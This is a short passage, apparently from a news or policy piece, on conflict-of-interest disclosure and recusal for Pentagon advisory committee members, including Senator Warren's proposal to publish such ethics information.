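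Disclosure and recusal might still work for an executive whose company sells to the Pentagon. In all three cases, the public could not see the adviser's full finances or a list of his recusals while he was serving. Warren has proposed a law that would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for advisory committee members. The Pentagon could do the same for Meridian without waiting for Congress.
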